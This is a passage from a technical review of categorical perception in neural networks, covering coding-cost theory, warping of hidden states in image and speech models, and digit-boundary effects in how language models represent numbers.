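Networks built on other principles produce similar curves. In 1977 Anderson and colleagues used a network whose units excite and inhibit each other until each reaches its upper or lower limit. Noisy inputs from between two prototypes settled into one or the other, which gave an S-shaped identification curve and a peak in discrimination. However, Anderson and colleagues counted two inputs as different only if they settled into different states, and otherwise treated the answer as a guess. The peak therefore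 followed from Liberman's naming rule and did not require any distance to stretch.

In 1996 Goldstone, Steyvers and Larimer used a network whose units each respond to one region of a continuum and gather where the network makes mistakes. They trained it on a series of 28 shapes, with the category boundary after the 10th shape in one condition and after the 18th in another. In each condition, the distance between the hidden states of neighbouring shapes was largest at or near the boundary the network had learned.

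Labels do not always determine where the boundary falls. Researchers passed the voice-onset-time continua from the chinchilla experiment through a computer model of the ear, then trained networks on only the two ends of each continuum. The networks placed the boundary at about 21 milliseconds between b and p, 33 between d and t, and 42 between g and k, compared with 27, 35 and 42 for human listeners. The training did not teach the networks to place the three boundaries differently, and the differences disappeared when an ordinary frequency analysis replaced the model of the ear. In this case, the networks learned an unevenness that was already present in the sounds and the early processing.

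Abrupt identification and a peak in discrimination can therefore come from feedback, units that gather near errors, ordinary training by error correction or the input itself. The effect is unsurprising in a new network, but the identification and discrimination curves alone are not enough to determine which mechanism produced it.

### When sorting changes the distances most

Categories that already differ a great deal from each other need little warping. Thériault, Pérez-Gay and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-induced categorical perception in a neural network model*, varied how much two categories differed. Each stimulus was a list of N features with values of −1 or 1. In k of the features, all members of one category shared a value and all members of the other had the opposite value. The remaining features were random. A network first learned to reconstruct the stimuli and then to classify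 them with at least 99 per cent accuracy. The fewer features distinguished the categories, the more learning to classify separated the two categories and compressed each of them.

If k of the N features mark the category and the rest are random, two members of the same category differ, on average, in half of the N − k random features. Two members of different categories differ in that many random features plus all k marking features. With 20 features of which 16 mark the category, the average counts are 2 and 18, so a network that only reconstructs its input already keeps the categories apart. With only 2 marking features, the counts are 9 and 11, and to classify well the network has to give those two features much more weight and the other 18 much less. At the lowest values of k, discarding so many features shrank all the distances, so the separation became weaker again but did not disappear.

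The stimuli may also affect how quickly the warping appears. In *Neural correlates of learned categorical perception of visual stimuli with local features* (2025), separation and compression jumped as soon as training with labels began. They had changed gradually in earlier models, which were trained on features spread over the whole stimulus. A small dataset and overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples too closely, exaggerated the jump.

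### What an efficient code would look like

The simulations show that warping happens, but not whether it helps. To address this, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal worked out the best hidden states for a classifier with noisy units. Let x be a stimulus's position on a continuum and r the hidden state it produces, which varies slightly from one presentation to the next. The readout estimates the probability of each category from r alone.

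The average cross-entropy then has three parts. The first is unavoidable because some stimuli are inherently ambiguous. The second depends on how well the readout uses r. The third, the coding cost, is the information about the category that noise destroys between x and r, which no readout can recover. A readout with large weights can make the answers abrupt, as shown earlier, but it amplifies the noise in the hidden states along with the differences between them. Training can therefore reduce the coding cost only by changing the hidden states.

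If the layer has many units, the coding cost is approximately

C = ½ ∫ [F_cat(x) / F_code(x)] p(x) dx

Here p(x) describes how common each stimulus is, so the integral is an average over the stimuli. Both F_cat and F_code are Fisher information, a statistical measure of how strongly a probability distribution changes when x changes a little. F_cat applies it to the category. If P(x) is the probability that stimulus x belongs to the first of two categories and P′(x) is its slope, then

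F_cat(x) = P′(x)² / [P(x)(1 − P(x))]

F_cat depends only on the categories, not on the network. F_code applies the same measure to the hidden state. F_code equals (f′(x)/σ)² for a single unit with average response f(x) and Gaussian noise of constant standard deviation σ. The values for independent units add up. F_code is therefore large where a small step in x moves the hidden state far relative to the noise, which is what stretching means here.

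Noise shifts a stimulus's encoded position on the continuum by roughly 1/√F_code. This shift changes the category probabilities a lot near the boundary but very little deep inside a category, so the loss is lowest when the network encodes position most precisely near the boundary.

Suppose that two places on the continuum are equally common, that F_cat is 4 at the first and 0.28 at the second, and that the network can divide a total F_code of 10 between them. An even split gives F_cat/F_code ratios of 0.80 and 0.06, a total of 0.86. Giving 7.9 to the first place and 2.1 to the second changes the ratios to 0.51 and 0.13 and lowers the total to 0.64, the minimum. When the total F_code is fixed in this way, F_code should be proportional to the square root of F_cat. Other limits lead to other relations, including F_code = F_cat, but F_code rises with F_cat in all of them.

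The link to human experiments is the sensitivity measure d′. For two stimuli separated by a small step δx, an observer who makes the best possible use of the hidden state has

d′ = |δx| √F_code(x)

A network that has reduced its coding cost should therefore show a peak in discrimination near the category boundary, even if it never labels either stimulus.

### The theory applied to two overlapping categories

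Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal tried this on two categories whose members follow bell curves centred at −0.5 and 0.5, each with a variance of 0.25. Both categories are equally common. Dividing one bell curve by the other gives e^(4x), so the probability that a stimulus belongs to the right-hand category is

P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−4x))

The slope of this curve is 4P(1 − P), and putting it into the formula for F_cat gives 16P(1 − P). The last column of the table shows d′ for a step of 0.1 if F_code equals F_cat.

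| Position x | Probability of right-hand category | F_cat | d′ for a step of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (boundary) | 0.50 | 4.0 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 3.1 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 (centre of category) | 0.88 | 1.7 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.3 | 0.05 |

By this measure, sensitivity to a step is nearly four times as high at the boundary as at x = 1. If F_code followed the square root of F_cat, sensitivity would be about twice as high. The theory therefore predicts the peak's location more firmly than its height. It also predicts a broad peak here, because the categories overlap heavily and F_cat is still above 3 a quarter of a unit from the boundary.

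A network with one hidden layer of 128 noisy units, trained to sort such stimuli, behaved as predicted. The neural distance between evenly spaced inputs was greatest at the boundary. The researchers also took 10,000 noisy hidden states per stimulus and calculated which input would have produced each state without noise. These reconstructed inputs were least scattered at the boundary. In a two-dimensional version, the scatter became narrow across the boundary but stayed wide along it, the direction in which a shift cannot change the category.

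*Category learning in deep neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2025) extended the theory to networks with many layers and showed that F_cat peaks at the boundary if both bell curves have the same width, but on the side of the wider category if they do not. With centres at −1 and 1 and standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.9, the boundary is at −0.09 and the peak is close by, at about 0.01. With standard deviations of 1 and 2, the boundary is at 0.24 and the peak at about 0.81. Neural distance can therefore peak slightly to one side of the point where the answers switch and still fit the theory.

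### Digits, cats and dogs

Real images have thousands of pixels and no obvious x. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal assume that a few numbers can still describe the differences relevant to the categories, and that learning has to find those numbers as well as stretch the space around the boundary. A continuum of images is then a path through the smaller space that those numbers define.

Their 2021 experiments began with a series of 16 images that change from a handwritten 4 to a 9, two digits that networks often confuse. The network had two hidden layers of 256 units. Before training, the neural distance between neighbouring images was roughly constant along the series. After training on all ten digits, the distance peaked clearly where the network's answer changed from 4 to 9, and the second layer was more categorical than the first. The images were the same both times, so uneven steps between them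 cannot explain why the peak appeared only after training.

To check that the result didn't depend on the choice of one pair of digits, the researchers averaged the distances over the 1,650 continua between digits that had passed their selection, this time in a network with three hidden layers. The average distance peaked at the boundary in all three layers, and the peak grew from one layer to the next.

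The experiment with photographs of cats and dogs used a network with six convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image. The network was trained ten times from different random weights on 25,000 pictures, and it classified about 95 per cent of new photographs correctly. It was then shown the circular series of generated images, in one version with close-ups of faces and in another with whole bodies. In the last hidden layer, neighbouring images lay far apart almost only where the series passed from one species to the other. The hidden states hardly moved on the dog-to-dog and cat-to-cat parts, even though the images changed there too. In the first convolutional layers, the distances followed the changes in the pixels and showed no clear peak between species. The last convolutional layers still separated different images of the same species, but the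 distance peaked at the boundary.

This gradual build-up may explain why people discriminate within categories better than the naming rule predicts. If listeners can draw on something like an intermediate layer, they should hear some differences within a category and still discriminate best across the boundary, without needing to name the sounds. The comparison is only suggestive, since nobody knows which stage of processing in the brain would correspond to that layer.

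Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal applied the categoricality index to the largest network in their study, VGG16, which has 16 layers of weights and sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. In copies with random weights, the index was about the same in every layer. In the trained network, the first convolutional layers scored little higher than the same layers with random weights, later ones scored more, and the last two fully connected layers, in which each unit receives input from the whole previous layer, scored highest. This shows that training separates the categories more in deeper layers. It is weaker evidence of stretching, because the index does not measure where a boundary lies.

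### Noise during training

In this theory, noise causes the warping, and people often add noise to networks deliberately. Dropout, for example, switches off a random selection of a layer's units at each training step, which usually helps the network handle new examples. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal suggest that warping partly explains this benefit. A given amount of noise in the hidden states corresponds to a small change in the input near a boundary, where the space is stretched, and to a larger change within a category, where it is compressed. Dropout would then act like extra training images that vary widely within a category but rarely cross into another.

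If so, layers that already separate the categories well should tolerate more dropout. The researchers tested this with a network that had two hidden layers and learned to sort small photographs into ten classes. They varied the dropout rate at one layer from 0 to 0.7 and kept the others at 0.2. The best rate rose with depth. A rate of 0.7 greatly harmed performance at the input but did little harm at the deepest hidden layer. This agrees with the common practice of using more dropout in later layers, and with experiments by Morerio and colleagues in which raising the rate during training worked better than keeping it fixed. The researchers acknowledge that their explanation is speculative. Late layers might also tolerate noise because fewer layers remain for it to disrupt.

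In a control experiment, the researchers trained a digit network without dropout. Its categoricality still rose with depth, and adding dropout made the rise only slightly steeper, so the categories can separate without deliberate noise. But without any noise, the coding cost is zero whether or not the hidden states are warped, so the theory gives no reason for warping and something else has to produce it.

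One possible explanation is the push near the boundary that Harnad and colleagues described, which comes from error correction and needs no noise. Another is that if training draws the members of each category together and moves the two groups apart, a continuous series of images from one group to the other has to cross the gap between them, usually near the boundary. Neither explanation rules out the coding cost, and the experiments with images do not distinguish between the three.

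### How far the theory reaches

The formula also requires many more units than relevant dimensions, and probabilities that change smoothly. It describes a network adapted to the true distribution of the stimuli, while real networks learn from a limited set of examples. The simulations suggest that the conclusion still holds when these conditions are not met, but there is no general proof.

Because the coding cost weights each stimulus by how often it occurs, p(x), it gives almost no weight to rare stimuli. Two overlapping bell curves produce many ambiguous stimuli, but cat and dog photographs include few animals halfway between the species. The theory therefore does little to explain why the hidden states stretch across the generated images in the middle of the cat-to-dog series, where the network had hardly any training examples. Continuity may explain that stretching better.

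Most of the experiments measured neural distance instead of F_code, which is hard to calculate in a deep network. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal tested this substitution on a series of 31 images running from a 4 to a 9. They added independent noise to each unit in the last hidden layer, which let them calculate F_code exactly, and averaged F_code over ten training runs. After training, F_code peaked near the boundary, and the neural distance, measured as cosine distance, matched it almost perfectly up to a constant scale factor. This is good evidence that the distance can replace F_code in this network. The substitution is difficult to check when noise is correlated between units, because calculating F_code exactly is then impractical.

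Many current models learn to predict rather than to assign labels such as "cat" and "dog". For a language model, predicting the next token is still classification, with every token in the vocabulary as a category, and the usual error measure is again cross-entropy. If the theory carries over, hidden states should stretch wherever a small change in the input greatly changes which tokens are likely to follow. Those places need not match the categories that people have in mind. Cacioli found warping in language models where numbers gain a digit, but the written form of the input also changes there, so the result does not show that prediction alone creates boundaries.

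With the place code, copying left all the lines equally far apart, and a boundary appeared only when the network had to sort them. But in the simulations by Thériault and colleagues, reconstruction alone separated the categories when most features differed between them. This suggests that a model trained to predict or reconstruct could form boundaries without labels, provided that the categories account for much of the variation in its data.

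## Speech and image models tested on continua

Speech models can show whether boundaries form without labels, because many of them learn mainly from unlabelled recordings. One of the most studied is Wav2Vec2, which researchers at Facebook released in 2020. Its first seven layers produce a hidden state for every 20 milliseconds of sound. The transformer layers above them (12 in the smaller version) let each hidden state also take in information from the rest of the recording. In pre-training, the main stage of training, the model predicted masked stretches of 960 hours of English speech. Some copies then learned to transcribe speech into letters in a shorter second stage, called fine-tuning.

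### A switch between l and r

De Heer Kloots and Zuidema gave Wav2Vec2 their 11-step series from "lih" to "rih", in a male and a female voice. If step 0 is a clear l and step 10 a clear r, the transcribing model's preferred letter changed only once, from L to R, at step 5. The hidden states in the last layer switched at the same step. To measure this, the researchers compared the hidden state for each sound X with the hidden states for the two ends of the series:

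sim(X, R) = D(X, L) / [D(X, L) + D(X, R)]

D is the neural distance, so the similarity is 0 at the l end, 1 at the r end and 0.5 where X is equally far from both. The measure does not use letters, so it also works on models that were never trained to transcribe.

This measure is good for locating a switch but a poor guide to how abrupt the switch is, because the cosine distance between two nearby directions grows roughly with the square of the angle between them. Even if the hidden state turned by the same small angle at every step, the similarity to r would follow an S-shaped curve, with values of 0.16 at step 3, 0.50 at step 5 and 0.84 at step 7.

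The more informative test changed the preceding consonant. English words can begin with "tr" but not "tl", and with "sl" but hardly ever with "sr". Massaro and Cohen had shown that listeners tend to hear whichever consonant English allows, so they more often hear the same ambiguous sound as r after t and as l after s. Wav2Vec2 had the same bias, switching to R at step 4 after t and at step 6 after s. The position of its boundary therefore depends on the sequences of sounds in its training data as well as on the sound itself.

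This context effect was absent in the first transformer layer, appeared around the fourth and lasted until the output. It was largest for the ambiguous sounds in the middle of the series, as it usually is in people. A copy that was only pre-trained showed a similar but weaker effect from the fourth or fifth layer, so the model did not need to learn letters to show it. The researchers found no clear effect in their two controls, the untrained model and the one trained on non-speech recordings. They tested only one pair of consonants in a few contexts, and they caution against general conclusions about unlabelled training.

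### Mandarin tones

A larger experiment on Mandarin supports that caution. In Mandarin, the pitch of a syllable distinguishes words. For example, "ba" means "to take" with tone 3, which is low and falling, and "father" with tone 4, which falls from a high start. After a syllable that ends on a high pitch, speakers start tone 3 higher, so it resembles tone 4. Listeners compensate for this. They hear ambiguous syllables as tone 3 more often after a high ending and as tone 4 more often after a low one, and their answers to syllables played alone fall in between.

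*Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models* (Kirby, Krehan and Gubian, 2026) tested two versions of Wav2Vec2 for this pattern. One was trained only to predict masked stretches of 1,000 hours of Mandarin speech, and the other was also trained to transcribe 178 hours of Mandarin. The researchers used recordings of 40 speakers to make about 13,700 series of 14 steps between the two tones.

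In the version with pre-training alone, the preceding tone did not change the similarity to the tone 4 end at any reported layer. In the fine-tuned version, the preceding tone changed it slightly, but not in the way it affects people. Tones 1 and 2 both end high and affect listeners alike, but in the model tone 2 had about the same effect as tone 4, which ends low.

Probes gave more favourable results. Context shifted their outputs in both versions of the model, and the eighth layer of the fine-tuned version came closest to the human pattern. But for syllables without context, the probes' outputs did not form an S-shaped curve at any layer. Kirby and colleagues note that the probes were trained on syllables in whole utterances, so isolated syllables differed from their training data. The probes were also trained on tone labels, so their success is only weak evidence of a boundary in the hidden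 states.

The English and Mandarin results do not necessarily conflict. Kirby and colleagues suggest that l and r vary less between speakers and contexts than tones do, because pitch also depends on the speaker's range, the intonation of the sentence and the neighbouring consonants. The tasks also differ in whether the context rules out one of the sounds. A model that predicts masked speech benefits from learning that "tl" hardly ever begins an English word, but Mandarin allows both tones after each of the contexts in the experiment, so the model can learn only how pitch is adjusted.

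### A model trained on syllables

Cho and colleagues used their 52 continua between rhyming words to measure how sharply several models separate the two ends. They trained their own model, Sylber, on unlabelled English speech. An earlier model divided each recording into segments that roughly match syllables and averaged its own hidden states over each segment. Sylber learned to produce that average throughout the segment, which makes its hidden states nearly constant within a syllable.

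On the Discriminability Index, a lower score means a sharper division, and a model that changes evenly scores 0.25.

| Representation of the sound | Discriminability Index |
|---|---|
| Spectrogram, with no learning | 0.196 |
| Wav2Vec2 | 0.174 |
| HuBERT | 0.141 |
| SDHuBERT, the starting point for Sylber | 0.131 |
| Sylber | 0.112 |

The spectrogram, a plain record of the energy at each frequency, scores 0.196. This is already below 0.25, so part of the apparent sharpness comes from the stimuli or the measure. The fair baseline is therefore the spectrogram's score, and Sylber's score is a little over half of that. Cho and colleagues call the result unexpected because Sylber's training does not require it to learn categories of sound.

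Differences in training goals do not clearly explain the middle of the table. HuBERT learns to predict which of a set of automatically formed clusters a masked stretch of sound belongs to, a form of classification that might sharpen boundaries. But the order of HuBERT and Wav2Vec2 reverses in the larger versions, where Wav2Vec2 scores 0.143 and HuBERT 0.170. The comparison also lacks an untrained network.

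The sounds people can easily tell apart also depend on the language they grew up with. In *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025) trained HuBERT on speech addressed to small children, first in Japanese or French and then in English. They tested it with an ABX task on English syllables such as "dig" and "dog", counting an answer as correct if the hidden states for X were closer to those for the matching syllable.

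People who start a second language late usually have more trouble with its sounds. In HuBERT, however, longer training on the first language left later English scores unchanged or improved them, although no model trained first on another language matched one trained on English from the start. Koga and colleagues also cite earlier work in which HuBERT and Wav2Vec2 showed no advantage for the sounds of their training language. These tests used clear syllables rather than continua, so they provide little evidence about peaks at a boundary, but they give reason to doubt that a human-like boundary in one experiment means human-like discrimination in general.

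### Colour borders in a network trained on objects

The most thorough search for boundaries in an image model concerns colour. De Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, studied ResNet-18, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 kinds of object but never taught colour names. They kept its layers fixed and replaced the readout with a new one, trained to sort coloured words on a grey background into four to nine classes. Each class had a narrow band of hues, and the bands were evenly spaced around the colour circle. The researchers then showed the network every hue and recorded where the readout's classification changed. They repeated this with slightly shifted bands, training 900 readouts in all.

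If a border stays in place when the bands move, that is a sign that the hidden states are warped. Suppose ten hues have evenly spaced hidden states and a readout puts its border halfway between the hidden states of its two training hues. Training on hues 2 and 7 puts the border at hue 4.5, and training on hues 4 and 9 moves it to hue 6.5. Now suppose the hidden states for hues 1 to 5 are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and those for hues 6 to 10 run from 2.0 to 2.4. The halfway points are now 1.1 and 1.3, so the border falls between hues 5 and 6 in both cases.

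In ResNet-18, the borders mostly stayed fixed and clustered at about seven places. To judge their stability, the researchers calculated how far one readout's borders had to shift to match another's. The distribution of these shifts overlapped by 74 per cent with that of a network trained directly on the seven colour categories, and by 48 per cent with that of a simulation in which the borders moved along with the bands. The distribution differed significantly from both. The network's colour space is thus closer to categorical than to continuous, but not purely categorical.

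A second test located the borders differently. If the borders are real, a new readout should learn faster when each of its classes lies between two neighbouring borders than when a class straddles one. De Vries and colleagues began with 100 random sets of seven borders, trained a readout briefly on each set, and kept and recombined the sets that gave the best accuracy. After 40 generations, the borders lay close to those from the first experiment, except for the one between green and turquoise, which had also been indistinct in that experiment.

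Similar borders appeared when the researchers varied the brightness of the stimuli, so hue alone was enough to produce them. Changing the training task had a larger effect. A network of the same design, trained on the same photographs to tell natural from man-made scenes, also had some fixed borders, but they did not divide the spectrum as people do. The colours in the photographs may still explain part of the result, because some of the borders fell in similar places when the researchers clustered those colours.

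Ten people, including two members of the research team, did a comparable task on a tablet. Each completed 1,225 trials, matching a central colour to the most similar of seven discs whose colours shifted between trials. The borders between their colour categories also stayed largely in place. For both the people and the network, the categories were narrow between red and yellow, and green was the widest. This agreement is better evidence of a shared boundary than a switch halfway between two sounds, because the network had to match people at several unevenly spaced borders.

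### Between a duck and a rabbit

Networks and people agreed less about morphed animals. In *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) made 300 images by blending a text-to-image generator's internal codes for "a duck" and "a rabbit" in five proportions, from 30 to 70 per cent rabbit. Nineteen people saw each image for half a second and chose one of the two names. The researchers gave the same images to eight image classifiers and sampled each classifier's answers from the probabilities it assigned to the two animals.

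People switched to "rabbit" close to the midpoint, between 47 and 49 per cent rabbit. The classifiers switched earlier, between 36 and 46 per cent, and most had steeper identification curves than people. A second series, from elephant to rabbit, gave broadly similar results. The classifiers may have switched early partly because their duck score came from only two labels, drake and red-breasted merganser, and some of the generated ducks may have matched neither.

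The steepness also depended on the images. Raising the generator's guidance scale, which sets how strongly the text controls the picture, from 2.5 to 5 increased the slope of the human curve from 3.9 to 6.2. The participants were the same, so only the images can explain the change. The human slope at 5 was also steeper than some classifiers' slopes at 2.5. Human and machine steepness can therefore be meaningfully compared only on the same images, and even then the comparison may reflect how confident the classifier's readout is.

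Hu and colleagues left vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text, to future work, but other research has tested how such models name colours. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that common colour names used by all the tested models, such as green, blue and pink, made up 67.7 per cent of the answers. Hue influenced the choice among common names more than brightness or saturation did. The models therefore group colours in similar ways, but these results do not establish whether they distinguish two greens less well than a green and a blue.

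### Does the graded detail survive?

A listener who labels a sound "b" may still hear how b-like it was, and the hidden states of some speech models also contain this graded information. *[b] = [d] - [t] + [p]* (Choi, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) showed that, in these hidden states, adding the difference between d and t to p gives roughly b. That difference represents voicing, the vibration of the vocal cords. The researchers added larger or smaller amounts of a voicing vector to the hidden states of the speech model WavLM and used a second network to turn the results back into sound. Voicing changed smoothly, levelling off only in consonants that were already voiced.

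This shows that hidden states can represent sounds between the categories. Choi and colleagues moved the hidden states directly instead of playing a continuum, so the result does not show that real intermediate sounds produce evenly spaced hidden states. The network that produced the sound may also have contributed to the smoothness.

Even Sylber keeps much of the detail. When Cho and colleagues reconstructed speech from its hidden states, vocal tract movements correlated at 0.96 with those in the original recordings, and pitch at 0.92. The pitch correlation fell to 0.77 when they replaced each hidden state with the nearest of 20,000 fixed values. Much of the loss in pitch therefore came from converting the hidden states into discrete units afterwards.

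A model can also retain detail internally without using it in its answer. In *VocalGrad*, Ryu and Yanaka (2026) tested audio language models, which accept sound and answer in text. They raised or lowered one property of a spoken clip, such as its volume or pitch, over a few seconds and asked for the direction of the change. The task tests whether fine acoustic differences affect the answer, but it does not test categories, because the sounds do not form a series from one category to another. People were right 94.4 per cent of the time. The best of the five models, Kimi-Audio, scored 51.8 per cent, where guessing would give 50. When the researchers used pure tones instead of speech, no model exceeded 70 per cent on any property, so the words in the clips were not the only obstacle.

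For changes in volume, background noise and roughness, however, a probe could read the direction almost perfectly from the models' last layer. Retraining only Kimi-Audio's readout raised its accuracy on these three to between 88 and 99 per cent. For pitch, retraining the readout gave only 57 per cent, while retraining all the layers gave 98.7. Some information about pitch was present in the early layers but became harder to extract closer to the output. A wrong or crude answer is therefore not enough to tell whether the readout failed to use available detail or the layers before it lost that detail.

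### Which results show categorical perception

Cacioli sets a strict standard for the three signs, requiring abrupt naming and warping as well as a discrimination peak higher than the names alone would predict.

| Study | Abrupt naming | Discrimination peak | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Heer Kloots and Zuidema: l and r | One switch | Not tested | Not shown |
| Kirby and colleagues: Mandarin tones | In probes, with context | Not tested | Not shown |
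| Cho and colleagues: rhyming words | No naming task | Not tested separately | Yes, strongest in Sylber |
| De Vries and colleagues: colours | Stable borders | Indirect, from speed of learning | Inferred from stable borders |
| Hu and colleagues: morphed animals | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |

By this standard, none of the five establishes all three signs. The colour study comes closest, because its second experiment tests a consequence of categorical perception that forcing an answer would not produce by itself. However, a network that quickly learns to group two hues may still be able to tell them apart. The earlier digit and cat-dog experiments measured naming and warping directly, but they too inferred discrimination from neural distance.

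Researchers could run the missing test by adding the same amount of random noise to the hidden states at every point along a continuum, measuring d′ for each pair of neighbouring stimuli, and comparing it with the d′ predicted from the model's own naming.

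## Language models reading numbers: boundaries made by the form of the input

The digit, animal and colour series changed in small steps throughout, so their boundaries must come at least partly from learning. Whole numbers are different because they increase evenly but their written form changes abruptly at 10 and 100, where it gains a digit. If a language model's hidden states depended only on a number's size, neighbouring numbers would not be unusually far apart at those points, so extra distance there suggests an effect of how numbers are written.

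A language model does not receive digits directly. A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and a number may become one token or several. The model replaces each token with a learned list of numbers, its embedding, which is the first hidden state. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models and early Llama models give every digit its own token, while newer Llama models have a single token for every number of up to three digits. The models in Cacioli's study of categorical perception need these numbers of tokens:

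| Model | 9 | 10 | 99 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Mistral, Phi-3.5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Mistral and Phi use one more because they add a token for the space before the number.

### Extra distance at 10 and 100

Cacioli tested six fairly small models, with 3.8 to 9.2 billion weights. Five were versions of Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and Phi tuned to follow instructions. The sixth was the base version of Llama, trained only to predict text. The study compared the distances between each model's hidden states with two templates, a plain logarithmic one and one with an added boundary.

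The boundary template fitted better in all six models, at each of the 15 to 23 middle layers used for the main test. It raised the rank correlation by only 0.02 to 0.09 at 10, but by 0.16 to 0.48 at 100. In the regression that first accounts for differences in size, crossing the boundary explained a further 5 per cent of the variation in distances in the instruction-tuned Llama, 27 per cent in Phi, and between 5 and 27 per cent in the other models. The base Llama had about the same warping as the tuned one, so instruction tuning did not create it.

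The step from 9 to 10 is the clearest evidence. On a smooth logarithmic scale, it would be about 1.05 times as long as the average of the other steps between 4 and 20. It was 1.4 times as long in Phi, 2.3 times as long in Mistral, and between those values in the other models. At the control position of 15, the ratio stayed between 0.92 and 1.07, and the plain template fitted better in every model.

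The control at 150 was less clear, because the boundary template still had an advantage of 0.01 to 0.04. Cacioli suggests the effect of 100 may leak into this control, but every number in that series has three digits. Splitting a series into a lower and an upper half may capture part of a smooth change, even without a sharp boundary. This weakens the template result for the instruction-tuned Llama, whose gain of 0.023 at 10 is not much larger than its gain of 0.017 at 150.

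Cacioli attributes the larger effect at 100 to a bigger break in the input, where the numbers of characters and tokens both change. But the step to 10 also adds one character and, in the same models, one token. Llama's token count changes at neither boundary, yet its effect grew the most from 10 to 100, about thirteenfold. The larger effect could instead come from spelling, since turning 9 into 10 takes two single-character edits and turning 99 into 100 takes three. It could also come from the range of each series. The natural logarithm rises by 1.61 from 4 to 20 but by only 0.62 from 70 to 130, so differences in size are smaller in the series around 100, and the boundary there may stand out more even if the break is no larger.

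In five of the six models, crossing the boundary added roughly the same distance between two numbers, whether they were close or far apart. The numbers therefore behave like two groups pushed apart, which does not require any compression within either group.

The closest to a replication is Cacioli's own companion study, *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), which tested two of the same models on 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. Size on a logarithmic scale accounted for 55 to 63 per cent of the variation in distances between the models' representations, and the number of digits accounted for 8 to 15 per cent. The digit boundary is real in these models, but it is secondary to size in how they represent numbers.

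### Is the written form the cause?

Part of Cacioli's evidence that the written form matters comes from series that cross a boundary without gaining a digit. The plain template fitted better in all six models at the boundary between cold and hot temperatures, about 22 °C. It also fitted better at 43 °C, where no familiar category changes. Cacioli concludes that a break in format is enough to produce warping, and that knowing a category from language was not enough here.

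The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker. "Hot" and "cold" have no fixed dividing line, and Cacioli accepts that a sharper distinction, such as singular versus plural, would be a better test. In four of the six models, the hot-cold template did less badly than the template at 43 °C. That could be a weak effect of the category or only an effect of where the split fell in the series.

Cacioli used 17 invented words to test the effect of order without digits. When the prompt gave no order for the words, the boundary template gained almost nothing in any model. When the prompt stated the order, the template gained 0.004 to 0.017. The gain for real numbers at 10 was about twice this in Qwen and the instruction-tuned Llama, and 8 to 16 times this in the other four models. Cacioli interprets the small gain for words as evidence that order alone can produce a weak boundary. But nothing distinguished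 the words on one side of the supposed boundary from those on the other, so the gain may only reflect how much this template gains from any ordered series.

Llama's tokeniser turns 9 into entry 24 of the vocabulary and 10 into entry 605, and neither number encodes how many characters the token has. Llama never receives the characters, so it can only have learned the difference from how the two tokens occur in text. Its boundary is therefore a product of training, even if the writing system is the ultimate cause. This counts against Cacioli's conclusion that a change in the number of characters is enough to cause warping.

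*Convergent Evolution* (2026) also found evidence that models learn about the written form of numbers. Probes recovered the last digit of single-token numbers almost perfectly from the embeddings of GPT-2 and a small Llama model, but did no better than chance on the remainder after division by 7. Both are arithmetical facts about a number, but only the last digit is visible when it is written down.

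Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999, where each number was a single token. On average, difference in size on a logarithmic scale explained 61 per cent of the variation in ratings. Edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one number into the other, explained 21 per cent, and the two together explained 73 per cent. Mixing the two kinds of similarity can lead to mistakes. In one test, a model had to choose whether 685 or 791 parts per million of a chemical was closer to the required 785. The wrong answer, 685, shares more digits with 785. Llama-3.1-8B made this kind of error in 37 per cent of cases and GPT-4o in 0.02 per cent.

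One could separate the effect of tokens from that of characters by giving the same model "10" as one token and then as "1" followed by "0", and measuring the distance between 9 and 10 each time. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) changed the tokens of whole test questions while keeping the text the same. Earlier work had found that models answering in English coped well, but across 27 languages the scores of Llama-3.1-8B fell by 24 per cent on average and those of Gemma-3-12B by 10 per cent. They did not measure distances between numbers, so it is still unknown how much tokens contribute to the warping.

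### Warping without naming

Cacioli also asked the five instruction-tuned models to name the category of each number, using three wordings. The clearest results came from asking whether a number had one digit or two. Gemma's answers switched abruptly at exactly 10, and Qwen's switched at 11 or 12. Llama's probabilities changed gradually but never crossed one half, while those of Mistral and Phi stayed close to one half. Cacioli calls the combination of warping and naming "classic" categorical perception and warping alone "structural" categorical perception.

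The steepness of a model's identification curve did not predict the strength of its warping, though a relation could easily go unnoticed with only six models. Phi clearly shows that warping does not require naming. Its answers gave no sign of the category, yet the boundary explained more of the variation in its distances than in any other model's.

The split between the models may depend on the questions, however, so it is premature to call it a property of the architecture, as Cacioli does. Only Qwen's boundary stayed in place across the three wordings. Gemma's moved by more than two steps, although one wording contrasted "small" with "large", and the boundary between those need not be at 10. Mistral mostly chose an option by its position in the list. It did the same in Cacioli's companion study, where it scored 50 per cent on comparisons as simple as 47 and 83, but it compared numbers almost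 perfectly in the study of categorical perception. A model that fails to name a category in one format may still name it in another.

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, found a similar gap between hidden states and answers. They asked models to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. In seven models with 7 or 8 billion weights, probes identified the larger number from the hidden states more than 90 per cent of the time, but the models answered correctly only 50 to 70 per cent of the time. The comparison favours the probes, which had been trained on the task, while the models were given a single example. Fine-tuning the models on the task raised their average accuracy from 57 to 92 per cent.

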